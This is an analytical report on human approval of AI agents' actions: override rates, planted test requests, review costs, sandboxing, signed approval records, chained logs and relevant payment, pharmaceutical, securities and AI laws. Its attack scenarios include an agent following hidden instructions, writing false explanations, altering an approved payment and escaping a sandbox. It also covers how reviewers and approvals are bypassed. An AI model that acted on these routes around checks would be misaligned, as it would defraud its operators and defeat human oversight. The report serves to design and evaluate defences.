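A firm that wants to know whether its reviewers are paying attention usually starts with the override rate, the share of requests they refuse. A rate near zero looks like rubber-stamping. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure of 93% for the share of permission requests that users of Claude Code approve, as a sign of approval fatigue. But if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Consider three invented reviewers at a firm where 1% of requests are harmful:

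| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses one in 20 at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Reads every request | 76% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

The random reviewer looks the most vigilant when judged by override rate. If a regulator required a minimum rate, reviewers would refuse more correct payments. A falling rate can also be a good sign, because the rate would fall whenever the agent improved. The override rate is useful only alongside a check of whether the refusals were justified.

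Response times are easy to record and expose the worst cases, such as someone approving a 40,000 euro payment in one second without reading the invoice. Otherwise, response times are a poor measure of how carefully people review. In the approval experiment, volunteers with the summary decided about five seconds faster than those with the log, and they approved fewer unsafe actions. A long response time may mean that the reviewer read carefully, found the screen confusing or took a break. If the firm sets a minimum time, reviewers can wait without reading anything.

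A firm can measure more directly whether its reviewers stop harmful actions by planting invented harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers refuse. The harness must block the planted actions even when a reviewer approves them, or the test would cause real harm. The firm should also plant similar but harmless requests, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything gets a perfect score. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues reported approvals of both harmless and unsafe requests.

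Planted cases can mislead as well:

- If they are too easy, or have a recognisable style, reviewers learn to spot the tests instead of the harm. A payment to an obviously fake company says little about how they would treat report.csv.
- If they are frequent, they change the behaviour they measure. At 11 real requests a day, one planted case a day would raise the share of harmful requests from 1% to about 9%, and people look harder for something they often find.
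- If they are rare, the result is mostly noise. A reviewer who stops 12 of 20 planted cases has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.
- If the right answer is debatable, the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the test. When Turan had an AI model judge his 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87.

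The last problem is the easiest to avoid. A planted request should break a written instruction, such as one to send totals only, so that nobody can argue about what the reviewer should have done. A firm with one or two reviewers would find it harder to collect enough results, but a software supplier could pool results from the same tests across hundreds of customers.

The reviewers' score also needs a baseline. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. The wholesaler should therefore run the same planted cases through its blocking software without a person. If the software stops 18 of 20 and refuses no more harmless requests than the reviewer does, the reviewer's time is better spent on the cases the software can't assess.

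## How much less work does an action-based rule impose than a blanket one?

At 33 seconds a decision, the wholesaler's staff would spend about six minutes a day on approvals under its action-based rule, and more than nine hours if they had to approve every tool call. Classifying actions carelessly can undo much of that saving. For a firm with a single agent, waiting, interruptions and setting up the rule may take more time than the reviewing.

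### Six minutes or nine hours

The wholesaler's narrow rule requires approval for 11 of the agent's 40 daily messages, payments and deletions. The 33 seconds come from one experiment, in which Hossain and colleagues measured median times of 16.3 to 38.6 seconds, depending on the approval screen. The five minutes in the last row are an assumed time for a reviewer to open the invoice and compare it with the order.

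| Time per decision | All 1,000 calls | All 40 messages, payments and deletions | The 11 actions under the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 seconds | 4.5 hours | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 33 seconds | 9.2 hours | 22 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 38.6 seconds | 10.7 hours | 26 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 3.3 hours | 55 minutes |

The narrow rule cuts review time by 98.9% in every row, but only because the calculation assumes that a stock lookup takes as long to review as a large payment. Real reviewers would spend less time on the lookup. If they spent five minutes on each of the 11 listed actions and three seconds on each of the other 989 calls, the blanket rule would take 104 minutes a day and the narrow one 55, a saving of a little under half. But someone who approves a call in three seconds has barely read it, so the blanket rule takes this little time only if most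 calls aren't properly checked.

The 33-second figure is also a median. A few requests that take ten minutes to sort out hardly change the median but add a lot to the day's total, so the six-minute estimate is probably too low.

### Cautious labels and more agents

If a firm can be fined for failing to seek approval for a listed action but not for seeking approval too often, it has a reason to label doubtful tools as risky. Suppose this leads the wholesaler to require approval for 10% of its 960 daily reads and reversible edits, adding 96 requests a day. The table shows the result for one agent and for 100 similar agents, assuming each decision takes 33 seconds and each reviewer works eight hours a day.

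| Rule | Requests per agent | Review time, one agent | Review time, 100 agents | Full-time reviewers for 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 1,000 | 9.2 hours | 917 hours | 115 |
| All messages, payments and deletions | 40 | 22 minutes | 37 hours | 4.6 |
| Narrow rule | 11 | 6 minutes | 10 hours | 1.3 |
| Narrow rule with cautious labels | 107 | 59 minutes | 98 hours | 12 |

The cautious firm still reviews far fewer calls than it would under a blanket rule, but almost ten times as many as the narrow rule was meant to require. Nine in ten of its approval requests are for calls that were not meant to need approval.

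Mislabelling 3% of the harmless calls would add 29 requests, as many as extending the rule to every message and payment, however small. Reads and edits are so numerous that lawmakers who want to limit the workload have to consider how firms classify them as carefully as how many actions the law lists.

### What the review time leaves out

Suppose the agent works around the clock, its requests arrive evenly, and staff answer immediately between nine and five. About seven of the 11 daily requests arrive outside those hours and wait eight hours on average. Each day's requests take six minutes to review but wait a total of roughly 59 hours, before counting weekends. Much of this waiting is harmless, since an invoice due in two weeks can wait until morning. But a new customer who asks at ten in the evening whether the firm can deliver tomorrow may buy elsewhere.

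The delay also depends on whether the agent can do other work while it waits. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at a customer firm whose work across several code repositories used to stall until he approved access to folders. After the firm replaced most approvals with an automated check, both that work and unattended jobs, such as compiling daily notes, ran without interruption. This is a supplier's success story and gives no figure for the time lost.

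Interruptions may take more time than the reviews. Wang and colleagues note that approval prompts force developers to switch repeatedly between their own work and the agent's. Assuming an employee needs five minutes to get back to work after each of the 11 requests, the daily total rises from six minutes to about an hour. Handling the requests in two batches would cut it to 16 minutes, but requests would then wait for hours even during the working day.

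These costs change which actions are worth checking. The earlier approval test used a cost of 1 euro per review, which made approval worthwhile when an unrecoverable mistake would cost more than about 167 euros. For an employee who costs 40 euros an hour, 33 seconds of review and five minutes of interruption cost 3.70 euros, which raises the threshold to about 617 euros. If a lawyer at 240 euros an hour needs ten minutes to read an email about a contract, the check costs 40 euros and is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about 6,700 euros, assuming the same error rate and the same chance of catching a mistake.

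Someone also has to classify the agent's tools. If the wholesaler's agent has 60 tools and an employee spends ten minutes on each, the work takes ten hours, about as long as 100 days of reviews under the narrow rule. The employee has to repeat part of it whenever a supplier adds or changes a tool.

In Yan's experiment, participants who set their own rules received fewer approval requests than those who approved every action, but their total time, including the time spent setting the rules, was not reliably lower. The experiment simulated only one day, though, and a firm that uses the same rules for a year has much longer to make up the time spent setting them.

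### What human oversight costs a bank

Measured costs are scarce, and one published figure is secondhand and weaker than it sounds. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive of the database company MongoDB, attributes to the consultancy McKinsey the finding that oversight made up 70 to 75% of a banking agent's variable run costs. The article uses the figure to argue that approving too much can undermine the efficiency automation is meant to create.

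The original is in McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for business leaders, and concerns agents that perform a customer service task in banking. McKinsey writes that tokens (the units of text that AI providers charge for) "frequently" account for just 20 to 25% of these agents' variable costs, while human oversight accounts for 70 to 75%. McKinsey doesn't say how many agents it examined or how it measured the oversight. The percentages also leave out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

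Oversight can make up a large share of costs without being expensive. Suppose it accounts for 72.5% of variable costs, tokens for 22.5% and other items for 5%. If the price of tokens halved, oversight's share would rise to about 82%, even though nobody was doing any more reviewing.

We also can't tell from the figure how much a narrower rule would save, because McKinsey doesn't say how much of the agent's work people reviewed. McKinsey expects risk experts and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs in a different banking task, signing up new customers. If review of the customer service agent is similarly selective, oversight can dominate the variable costs even without a blanket rule, partly because specialists are expensive.

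McKinsey's example suggests that firms can afford a good deal of oversight. Two to four teams of people oversee the five to seven agents that open a bank account, yet McKinsey estimates that the total cost per customer could fall from $50–150 to $10–30. The estimate relies on standard benchmarks rather than one bank's accounts, and McKinsey advises companies on this kind of project.

### How a sandbox reduces requests

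A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can work freely because the operating system limits what it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. It works like this:

1. The user sets which folders the agent may change and which internet addresses it may contact.
2. The operating system applies the folder limits to the agent's commands and to any program those commands start.
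3. Internet traffic passes through a separate program outside the sandbox, which allows only the approved addresses.
4. The agent's commands run without approval inside these limits. If the agent tries to go beyond them, the user can allow or refuse the attempt.

The network and file limits are both necessary. If the agent could contact any address, it could send out secret keys it had read. If it could change any file, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then reach the internet.

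Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the 84% or which tasks it included. Claude Code had previously asked for permission before most commands and every file change, so the reduction is measured against something close to a blanket rule. The same reduction across the wholesaler's 1,000 calls would leave 160 requests and 88 minutes of review, compared with 11 requests under the narrow rule.

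The saving from a sandbox doesn't simply add to that of an action-based rule, because a sandbox mostly removes requests about local work, which a narrow rule doesn't cover anyway. A payment to a supplier or an email to a customer has to leave the sandbox, so a sandbox wouldn't remove requests to approve those. But it could help the firm that labelled 10% of its reads and edits as risky, by giving it a sound reason to exempt those that stay inside. If the sandbox removed 84% of the 96 extra requests, the firm would have about 26 requests a day instead of 107, and 14 minutes of review instead of 59.

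Sandboxes also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

### How often do deployed agents ask?

The best figures from 2026 come from coding, and they are rough. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers faced "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day from permission prompts. At 33 seconds each, 100 decisions would take 55 minutes. Users approved 97% of these prompts but only 61% of the plans Claude presented. They may examine a plan more closely because it covers more work, but they may also reject one because they prefer another method.

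Agents sometimes ask for approval even when no rule requires it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, Anthropic found that 11% of the times Claude stopped on its own were to get approval or confirmation, and 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches.

Anthropic estimated that 73% of its customers' tool calls outside Claude Code had some human involvement. That is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, and being involved is a much looser standard than approving the specific action. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. People therefore seem to supervise less closely when an agent takes many steps, which is when a blanket rule would require the most approvals.

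None of these figures measures the number of approval requests per agent in an ordinary business such as the wholesaler's. A legislator who wanted to estimate a rule's burden would have to ask firms to follow it for a few weeks and count the requests.

### Small firms and large ones

Classifying tools takes about the same time whether a firm runs one agent or 100 copies of it. The ten hours in the wholesaler's case would come to six minutes per agent at the firm with 100 copies. McKinsey gives a similar example, though for the cost of the whole agent rather than of approvals. Using a conversational agent to sign up 2,500 customers a year cost $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raised the cost to only $15,000 to $20,000. The cost per customer fell from $4–6 to $3–4.

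The difference is clearest in night cover. Keeping one person available at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees. A firm with 100 agents and ten hours of reviews a day might consider that. The wholesaler would be paying four people for six minutes of work a day, so it will leave the requests until morning or have the owner answer them by phone during the night.

Suppliers could remove much of the disadvantage by classifying their tools before selling them. If a supplier spent ten hours on this, that would be three minutes for each of 200 customers, though each customer would still have to check that its own backups and contacts matched the supplier's assumptions. Large firms need suppliers' help too. JPMorgan Chase notes in its *Response to Consultation* to the FSB that its controls over agents it buys may depend on what the supplier can do and is willing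 to disclose. It suggests that authorities should expect suppliers to maintain minimum controls. A wholesaler has even less power than the bank to negotiate these for itself.

A large firm also has extra work because it runs many kinds of agent, and each needs its own classification. It may have to send each request to the department that understands it. At the wholesaler, the person who approves the payment probably ordered the goods and so already understands the request.

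### Would a narrow rule still slow useful work?

The narrow rule requires approval for only 11 of 1,000 calls, but those 11 are more than a quarter of the 40 messages, payments and deletions that complete the agent's work. Reading an invoice, for example, achieves little until somebody pays it. A firm that bought the agent to handle orders overnight would find many of them unfinished in the morning.

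Industry objects partly to this delay and partly to having someone else choose where it occurs. GFMA wants firms to be free to decide how oversight works, as long as they remain accountable for it. JPMorgan Chase accepts the principle behind action-based rules. It wants firms to set limits according to an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact, with some actions banned and others needing approval from one or two people. But it opposes a uniform set of controls and warns that human review may have practical limits where several agents work together. Anthropic thinks it is too early for any law to prescribe a particular form of human involvement, and says that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

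Some evidence suggests that approvals slow people down. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, developers who let an automated check replace most prompts submitted about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for a project). These developers may have been more productive anyway, and more code changes don't always mean more useful software. Even taken at face value, the 25% reflects the slowdown from asking about most commands, and a rule that covered one call in 90 should slow developers down much less.

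Supporters of narrow rules can reply that a blanket rule imposes more work and that people are more likely to ignore it. Anthropic's figures support this. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A law could forbid such settings, but people could still approve prompts without reading them.

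Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the smaller experiments provide, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. The wholesaler's reviewer would take less than half an hour to reach the 50th request under a blanket rule, but most of a working week under the narrow rule.

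The result also counts against narrow rules, because 17% is a poor catch rate even for people who are still fresh. If the wholesaler's staff did no better, a 1-euro check on an unrecoverable payment would be worthwhile only above about 590 euros. If they caught only 5% of errors, the threshold would rise to 2,000 euros. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands without interrupting anyone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about damage, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its software outperforms them. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

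## What record can prove that a person approved an action?

A good record can prove that somebody used a particular employee's key to approve a specific action at a certain time, and that nobody has changed the entry since. It can't prove that the employee read the request or felt free to refuse it. Laws on payments, medicines, brokerage and AI each require part of such a record, but none clearly requires all of it for a payment by the wholesaler's agent.

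### One record for a 5,000 euro payment

Suppose the agent asks to pay an invoice of 5,000 euros, and the purchasing manager, Jana Novak, approves it on her phone. If the invoice later turns out to be fraudulent, the owner, an insurer or a court will want to know six things:

| What the record must establish | Entry for this payment | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which action the agent proposed | Request 318: pay 5,000.00 euros to Lindner Packaging, account ending 4471, for invoice 2207 | The harness's copy of the tool call |
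| What the approver saw | Copies of the approval screen, the invoice and the purchase order | The approval software |
| Who approved | Jana Novak, with a signature from the key on her phone | The phone |
| With what authority | She may approve payments up to 10,000 euros under the owner's signed policy, version 3 | The firm's policy file |
| When | Requested at 10:14:05 and approved at 10:16:40 on 3 November 2026 | An outside time service |
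| What happened next | Transfer of 5,000.00 euros to the account ending 4471 at 10:16:42, with the bank's reference | The bank |

None of these entries relies on the agent's own account of what it did, because an agent that follows hidden instructions may also write a false explanation. Novak can't sign the last entry because the transfer happens after she approves, so the harness has to add it as a second entry that refers to the first.

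Ordinary software might record an approval only as a line such as "request 318 approved by jnovak". An administrator can edit that line, and the agent may have caused it if it works under Novak's login. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists four recurring weaknesses in how agents log in to other services. One is that the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from those of the person whose login it uses.

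### From the exact content to a person

A hash is a short code, typically 64 letters and digits long, that a program calculates from any content. The same content always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of content with the same modern hash, so a hash can identify the content it was calculated from. But nobody can rebuild a screen from its hash, so the wholesaler also has to keep the screen and the invoice to show a court what Novak saw.

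A digital signature ties the hash to a key. Novak has two linked keys, one private and one public, which are very long numbers. Her phone combines the private key with the hash to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made from exactly this hash with the matching private key, but can't use the public key to forge a signature.

The phone ties the key to Novak, though less tightly. It keeps the private key in a secure chip and uses it only after checking a fingerprint or PIN. Passkeys, which many websites offer instead of passwords, can work this way. A colleague who knows the PIN could still approve payments as Novak. The signature can be traced to her only if the firm checked whose phone it was registering.

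The agent must also be unable to use the key, and a secure chip doesn't guarantee this. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, study agents that sign software and documents for their operators. A chip prevents the agent from copying the key, but once a signing session is open, the chip can't distinguish a request the operator wants from one that an attacker planted in an email. Their design therefore requires a person's approval whenever nobody has fixed the content in advance.

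### If the amount changes after signing

The payment software can use these tools to enforce a bound approval. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened:

1. The harness writes the payment as a fixed text containing the request number, amount, account and invoice. Its hash is 8f3a.
2. Novak's phone shows her the payment. She approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone signs 8f3a.
3. The agent, or somebody attacking it, changes the amount to 50,000 euros.
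4. Before sending the payment, the payment software calculates the hash again from the details it is about to send. The hash is now c21d.
5. The software checks Novak's signature against c21d. They don't match, so no money moves.

A signature protects the firm only if some program makes this comparison before the payment. Even then, it catches some changes and misses others:

| What goes wrong | Does the signature match? | Result |
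|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the amount or account | No | The payment stops |
| The agent sends the approved payment twice | Yes | The second payment stops only if the software rejects used request numbers |
| The approved text names the supplier but not the account, and the agent changes the account in the supplier file | Yes | The money goes to the wrong account |
| The invoice was fraudulent from the start | Yes | The payment goes through |

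The firm can prevent the third error by including the account number in the signed text. If Novak signs only "send report.csv to the auditor", the agent can replace the file's contents afterwards, so the signed text should also include a hash of the file. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which a coding agent's software executes something other than what the user approved. Their own software ties each approval to the details the reviewer saw and checks again if those details change.

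A false display is harder to catch because the chip signs a hash, which a person can't interpret. If malicious software shows Novak 5,000 euros but gives the chip the hash for 50,000, her signature will match the fraudulent payment. The program that displays the request therefore needs as much protection as the key.

### A log that exposes later changes

In a chained log, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator later changes the amount in entry 318, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 319. To hide the change, the administrator would have to rewrite entry 319 and every entry after it.

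Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the hash chain in seconds. To guard against this, the firm regularly sends the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. The service learns nothing about the payments, but the administrator can no longer rebuild the chain without contradicting the service's copy.

In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes doing this with qualified timestamps, which EU law presumes to be accurate unless someone shows otherwise. He acknowledges that the firm could still suppress an entry before the next timestamp. If the wholesaler sends its hash at midnight, somebody could delete a morning approval at noon and rebuild the few entries that followed. Shorter intervals narrow this gap but cost more. In Ganesan's design, every signed request to an outside service carries the latest hash, so the bank would get a copy with each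 payment.

Ganesan calls such a log "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof" because an administrator can stop the log, but doing so leaves a visible gap. IMDA's framework describes the log of Terminal 3's payroll agent as tamper-proof, a claim that a chain of hashes can't support by itself.

Even a perfect chain can be incomplete, because it can't show actions that were never recorded in it. Racioppi's answer is to route every tool call through one program that keeps the log, and to have the tools refuse connections from anywhere else. If the wholesaler forgot about an old bank login, the agent could still use it to make a payment without leaving a log entry, though the payment would appear on the bank statement.

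*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a signature shows which key produced a record, but not which software was running at the time. If someone had secretly replaced the AI model or disabled a safety filter, the signed record could look correct and still misrepresent the system. This matters a great deal if a firm must prove that it ran a particular audited model, but less for request 318, because the bank independently confirms the amount and the account.

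### What existing laws would show

The European Commission's regulation on payment authentication comes closest to requiring an approval bound to one action, because the payer's code works only for one amount and payee. Banks must also protect the accuracy of what the payer sees throughout the process, which addresses the problem of a false display. They can choose the technology, and a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options. A signature is better evidence because an outsider can check it with the public key, whereas a one-time password is usually proof only when combined with the bank's own records.

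The rule is looser for batches, where the code has to match only the total and the list of payees. Suppose Novak authorises 9,000 euros for three suppliers, split into 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. On a literal reading, the agent could swap the first and last amounts without invalidating the code. A rule for agents should require the approval to cover each payee's amount.

Under the EU's current payment services directive, if a payer denies having authorised a payment, the bank's record that someone used the payer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that they did.

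American rules for the pharmaceutical and food industries focus more on the signer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), to electronic records that its other regulations require, such as a drug manufacturer's production records. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. The firm must verify each person's identity before giving them a signature, and nobody else may use it. The system must check that the person has the authority to sign.

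The "meaning" field would improve the wholesaler's record by showing whether Novak compared the invoice with the order or only released a payment that a colleague had already checked.

Part 11 also makes repeated signing easier. In one continuous session, the first signature requires every component, such as a user name and password, while later ones can require just one. Novak could therefore handle a batch of requests quickly, but might start to sign the later ones without thinking.

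American broker-dealer rules are mainly about preserving records. Under SEC Rule 17a-4, firms that keep records electronically can either store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion from which an investigator can recreate the original. The SEC explained that the second option would let many firms use their existing business systems, which would suit a wholesaler too.

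The SEC's rule requires the audit trail to identify the individual who created, changed or deleted a record "if applicable". It doesn't specify what a firm should enter when an AI agent did so, or which actions need approval. FINRA requires firms to record the name of the principal who approved an advertisement, and the SEC's rule helps preserve that name.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. The log must identify the people who verified a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, where the Act also requires a two-person check. A recruitment agent's log could therefore comply without showing who approved a rejection.

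Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this minimum. Six months is short for payments, because auditors doing an annual audit may find a false invoice ten months after someone approved it.

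| Rule | What it would show about an agent's action | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| EU payment linking | The amount and payee that the payer's code covered | Whether a person or software supplied the code, and whether the invoice was genuine |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Who signed which record, when, and what the signature meant | What was on the screen, and whether the executed action matched |
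| SEC Rule 17a-4 | The original record and any later changes | Whether anybody had to approve the action |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events while a high-risk system was running | Who approved an action, except for biometric matches |

The wholesaler could avoid all four, because its bank may skip the code for a business-only connection, it makes no medicines, it sells no securities, and its invoice agent isn't high-risk.

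### Proposals for agents

Ganesan and Racioppi both want a person to sign a mandate that limits what the agent may do, and both require fresh approval for selected actions. In Ganesan's design, the outside service checks the approval, so a bank could refuse a payment that lacks a valid approval even if the wholesaler's own software had failed. Racioppi instead puts the check in a program between the agent and its tools. A firm can install this program without asking its bank to change anything.

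Ganesan gives the agent's keys to a separate program that the agent can't control. If the mandate lists an action as needing approval, this program sends a summary to the approver's phone, and the phone signs the hash of that action. Each signed request has one marker showing whether the agent was acting within its mandate and a second showing whether a person approved that specific action. A compulsory rule should require the second marker for listed actions, because otherwise a firm could present a broad monthly mandate as if somebody had approved each payment.

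The design reuses existing standards, including the one behind passkeys, but services would still have to adopt it. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the common standard for giving a program limited access to an account. A fixed key shows a service only that the caller has the key.

ID-JAG, a newer extension of OAuth, lets a company's login system decide which applications an agent may reach. Ganesan objects that ID-JAG depends on the user's login session and carries no evidence about the agent's key. It could help show that Novak had logged in that morning, but not that she approved request 318.

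Racioppi's mandates document authority better. For each tool, the mandate states whether the agent may use it freely, must ask first or may not use it, and it can limit single amounts and totals. Ordinary software applies these limits without an AI model. The approver sees the clause that triggered the request next to the action. The log records which version of the mandate applied and whether each condition held, so an auditor can tell whether Novak's limit was already 10,000 euros that day or was changed to that amount later.

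He also lets a manager approve a blocked or held action retroactively, by adding an entry and leaving the original unchanged. This keeps the record accurate, but it shouldn't satisfy a rule that requires prior approval. If the agent paid at 10:16 and Novak signed at 11:00, the record should count as evidence of a breach.

Neither design is proven in practice. Ganesan has not built a full implementation. Racioppi, who works for the Italian company Hyperlabs, describes a system under construction and reports no measurements. One of his planned tests, the most important for the log's value as evidence, would check whether the log misses any tool calls when the program crashes. He also models mandates on a contract in Italian civil law but accepts that courts have not settled whether this reading is correct.

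### What no record proves

In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the exact details of each tool call approved 52 of 120 unsafe actions. Signatures and a chained log could have recorded all 52 approvals flawlessly. On questions about what they had seen, volunteers with the exact details got 67.9% right, and those with the summary screen got 81.7%. A stored copy of the screen therefore shows what information an approver had, but doesn't prove that she understood it.

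A record also can't show that Novak was free to refuse. If her manager told her to clear all requests by four o'clock, or criticised her for her last refusal, her signature looks the same as one she gave willingly. A written justification reveals a little more, but people can paste the same sentence every time. A firm needs to measure reviewers' attention separately, for example by planting harmful requests and seeing whether reviewers refuse them.

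A strong record could also make it too easy to blame the approver. Part 11 requires written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their signatures. This is reasonable for a chemist who signs her own test results. It is less fair to Novak if the screen left out the file's history and she had 20 seconds to decide. The record should therefore include what might excuse her, such as what evidence was missing, how long she had to decide, and whether somebody overruled an earlier refusal.

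### The record is also a file on the employee

The log records when Novak works, how fast she decides and how often she refuses. An approver who handles 11 requests a day would generate about 2,400 entries in a working year. IMDA suggests analysing such data to find "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, because the difference may indicate that oversight has failed. But a reviewer may be an outlier because she is the only one who reads the invoices. If the firm used the analysis in performance reviews, employees would have a reason to approve at the same rate as their colleagues.

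European law offers some protection. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. An AI tool that searches for outliers could itself be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A simple spreadsheet of response times probably wouldn't be, though the GDPR would still apply to it.

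Good design can reduce how much the log reveals. With a passkey, the fingerprint stays on the phone, and the service receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. Terminal 3's payroll agent receives reference codes for employees instead of their salaries or bank details, so it can't copy those details into its own notes. A firm could also delete response times after a few months while keeping the approvals for as long as it keeps its accounts.

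Deleting personal data from a chained log is harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain. Racioppi would put only the hashes of sensitive values in the log. The firm can then keep the values elsewhere and delete them later without breaking the chain. It should add a secret random number to each value before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could hash every amount up to 10,000 euros, a million possibilities counting cents, and find the one that matches an employee's expense claim almost at once.

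## Who would have to comply, and how would a regulator find breaches?

The deployer should have the main duty to comply, because it knows what an action means for its business and can hold the action until someone approves it. Suppliers of agent software could also be required to build in a working approval step, and banks could refuse large payments that lack an approval. Finding breaches is harder. If 1% of covered actions lack approval, a random sample of 300 log entries will probably include at least one of them, but no sample can reveal an action missing from the log. Audits under the AI laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 wouldn't check whether anyone approved the wholesaler's payments.

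### Four possible addressees

IMDA describes a chain from model developers, through suppliers of platforms, tools and apps, to deployers and end users. Lawmakers could place the duty at several points in this chain, or on the outside service that carries out the action.

| Addressee | What it can see | What it can block | Agents that escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text going into and out of its model, including proposed tool calls | Single calls, if the model refuses to produce them, or a customer's whole account | Agents built on downloaded models |
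| Supplier of the agent software | Every tool call and approval, if the software reports back | Any listed call, through a checkpoint that users can't switch off | Open-source or home-made software without the checkpoint |
| Deployer | Its own contacts, backups, contracts and logs | Any action, by holding it or withholding the login it needs | Anonymous deployers' agents, and agents that employees run in secret |
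| Service that carries out the action | The final request, whichever model produced it | Only actions on its own service | Agents whose actions need no outside service, such as deleting a local file |

Model developers are few and easy to find, but they can't tell whether an email is going to a new recipient or whether a file has a backup. Gardhouse and Oueslati add that several agents interacting can cause harm even if no single model output is harmful. The EU's code of practice for developers acknowledges this risk but doesn't settle whether developers bear any responsibility for it.

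A software supplier can build the approval checkpoint once for thousands of customers, and a regulator can test it in a laboratory. But a supplier whose program runs on the customer's own computers may not see what the program does after the sale, so the supplier's duty would have to cover how the program is designed.

The deployer has the best information, but it also saves money by skipping approvals. A large deployer may not know how many agents it has. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB that firms can't govern AI they don't know about and should continuously search for unrecorded tools. IMDA recommends that firms give each agent a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and keep a central list of agents, which an inspector would want to see first.

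Neither of the first two addressees can control someone who runs open-source software and a downloaded model at home. He is still a deployer, but a regulator may have no way to find him. Only the outside service can stop his agent, and the information it has about him varies. His bank has his name, but a blogging site may have only an invented one. Some firms might also move their agents to countries with laxer rules.

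### Why a bank can refuse a transfer

Money in a bank account is an entry in the bank's records, so a transfer can't happen without the bank. The bank has a licence that a regulator can revoke, must verify its customers' identities, and receives the amount and payee in standard fields. It could also require a field for a person's signature on any payment above the limit.

A bank would need legal grounds to refuse an agent's payment because it lacked human approval. Under current EU payment law, a bank generally can't refuse an authorised order that meets the terms of the customer's contract, unless another law prohibits the payment. The bank would also have to know that an agent was paying. If agents had their own logins, the bank could apply the rule only to those logins, and a deployer that let its agent use an employee's login would be in breach. Checks by banks would miss payments from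 an agent that holds its own cryptocurrency keys, because it can pay without a bank.

Email has no comparable gatekeeper. Anyone can run a mail server without a licence, and a server can't detect whether a person or an agent wrote a message. The large providers do have some power. Since 2024, Gmail has required bulk senders to authenticate their messages, and most businesses need Gmail to accept their mail. But this authentication only shows which domain sent a message, not whether anyone read it first.

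Deletions often involve no outside party. Cloud hosts are a partial exception, since Amazon's S3 storage service lets customers require a one-time code before anyone permanently deletes a stored version of a file. But the customer decides whether to use this setting, and a firm that runs its own server has no host to impose it. For most messages and deletions, a rule would depend on the deployer's harness and on a regulator who checks afterwards.

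### How breaches come to light

An inspector who visits a firm can check the agent's permission settings and have it attempt a test payment above the limit, which would expose a disabled checkpoint within minutes. Reading the firm's policies would reveal much less. EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations govern AI, told the FSB that it sees a gap between what organisations attest and what their evidence supports. EthicAI sells such assessments, but it also cites research by Britain's data protection regulator, which found that organisations routinely described recruitment software as decision support when nobody was meaningfully overseeing it.

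Complaints are most useful for payments, because someone usually notices missing money. The recipient of an email can't tell whether anyone approved it.

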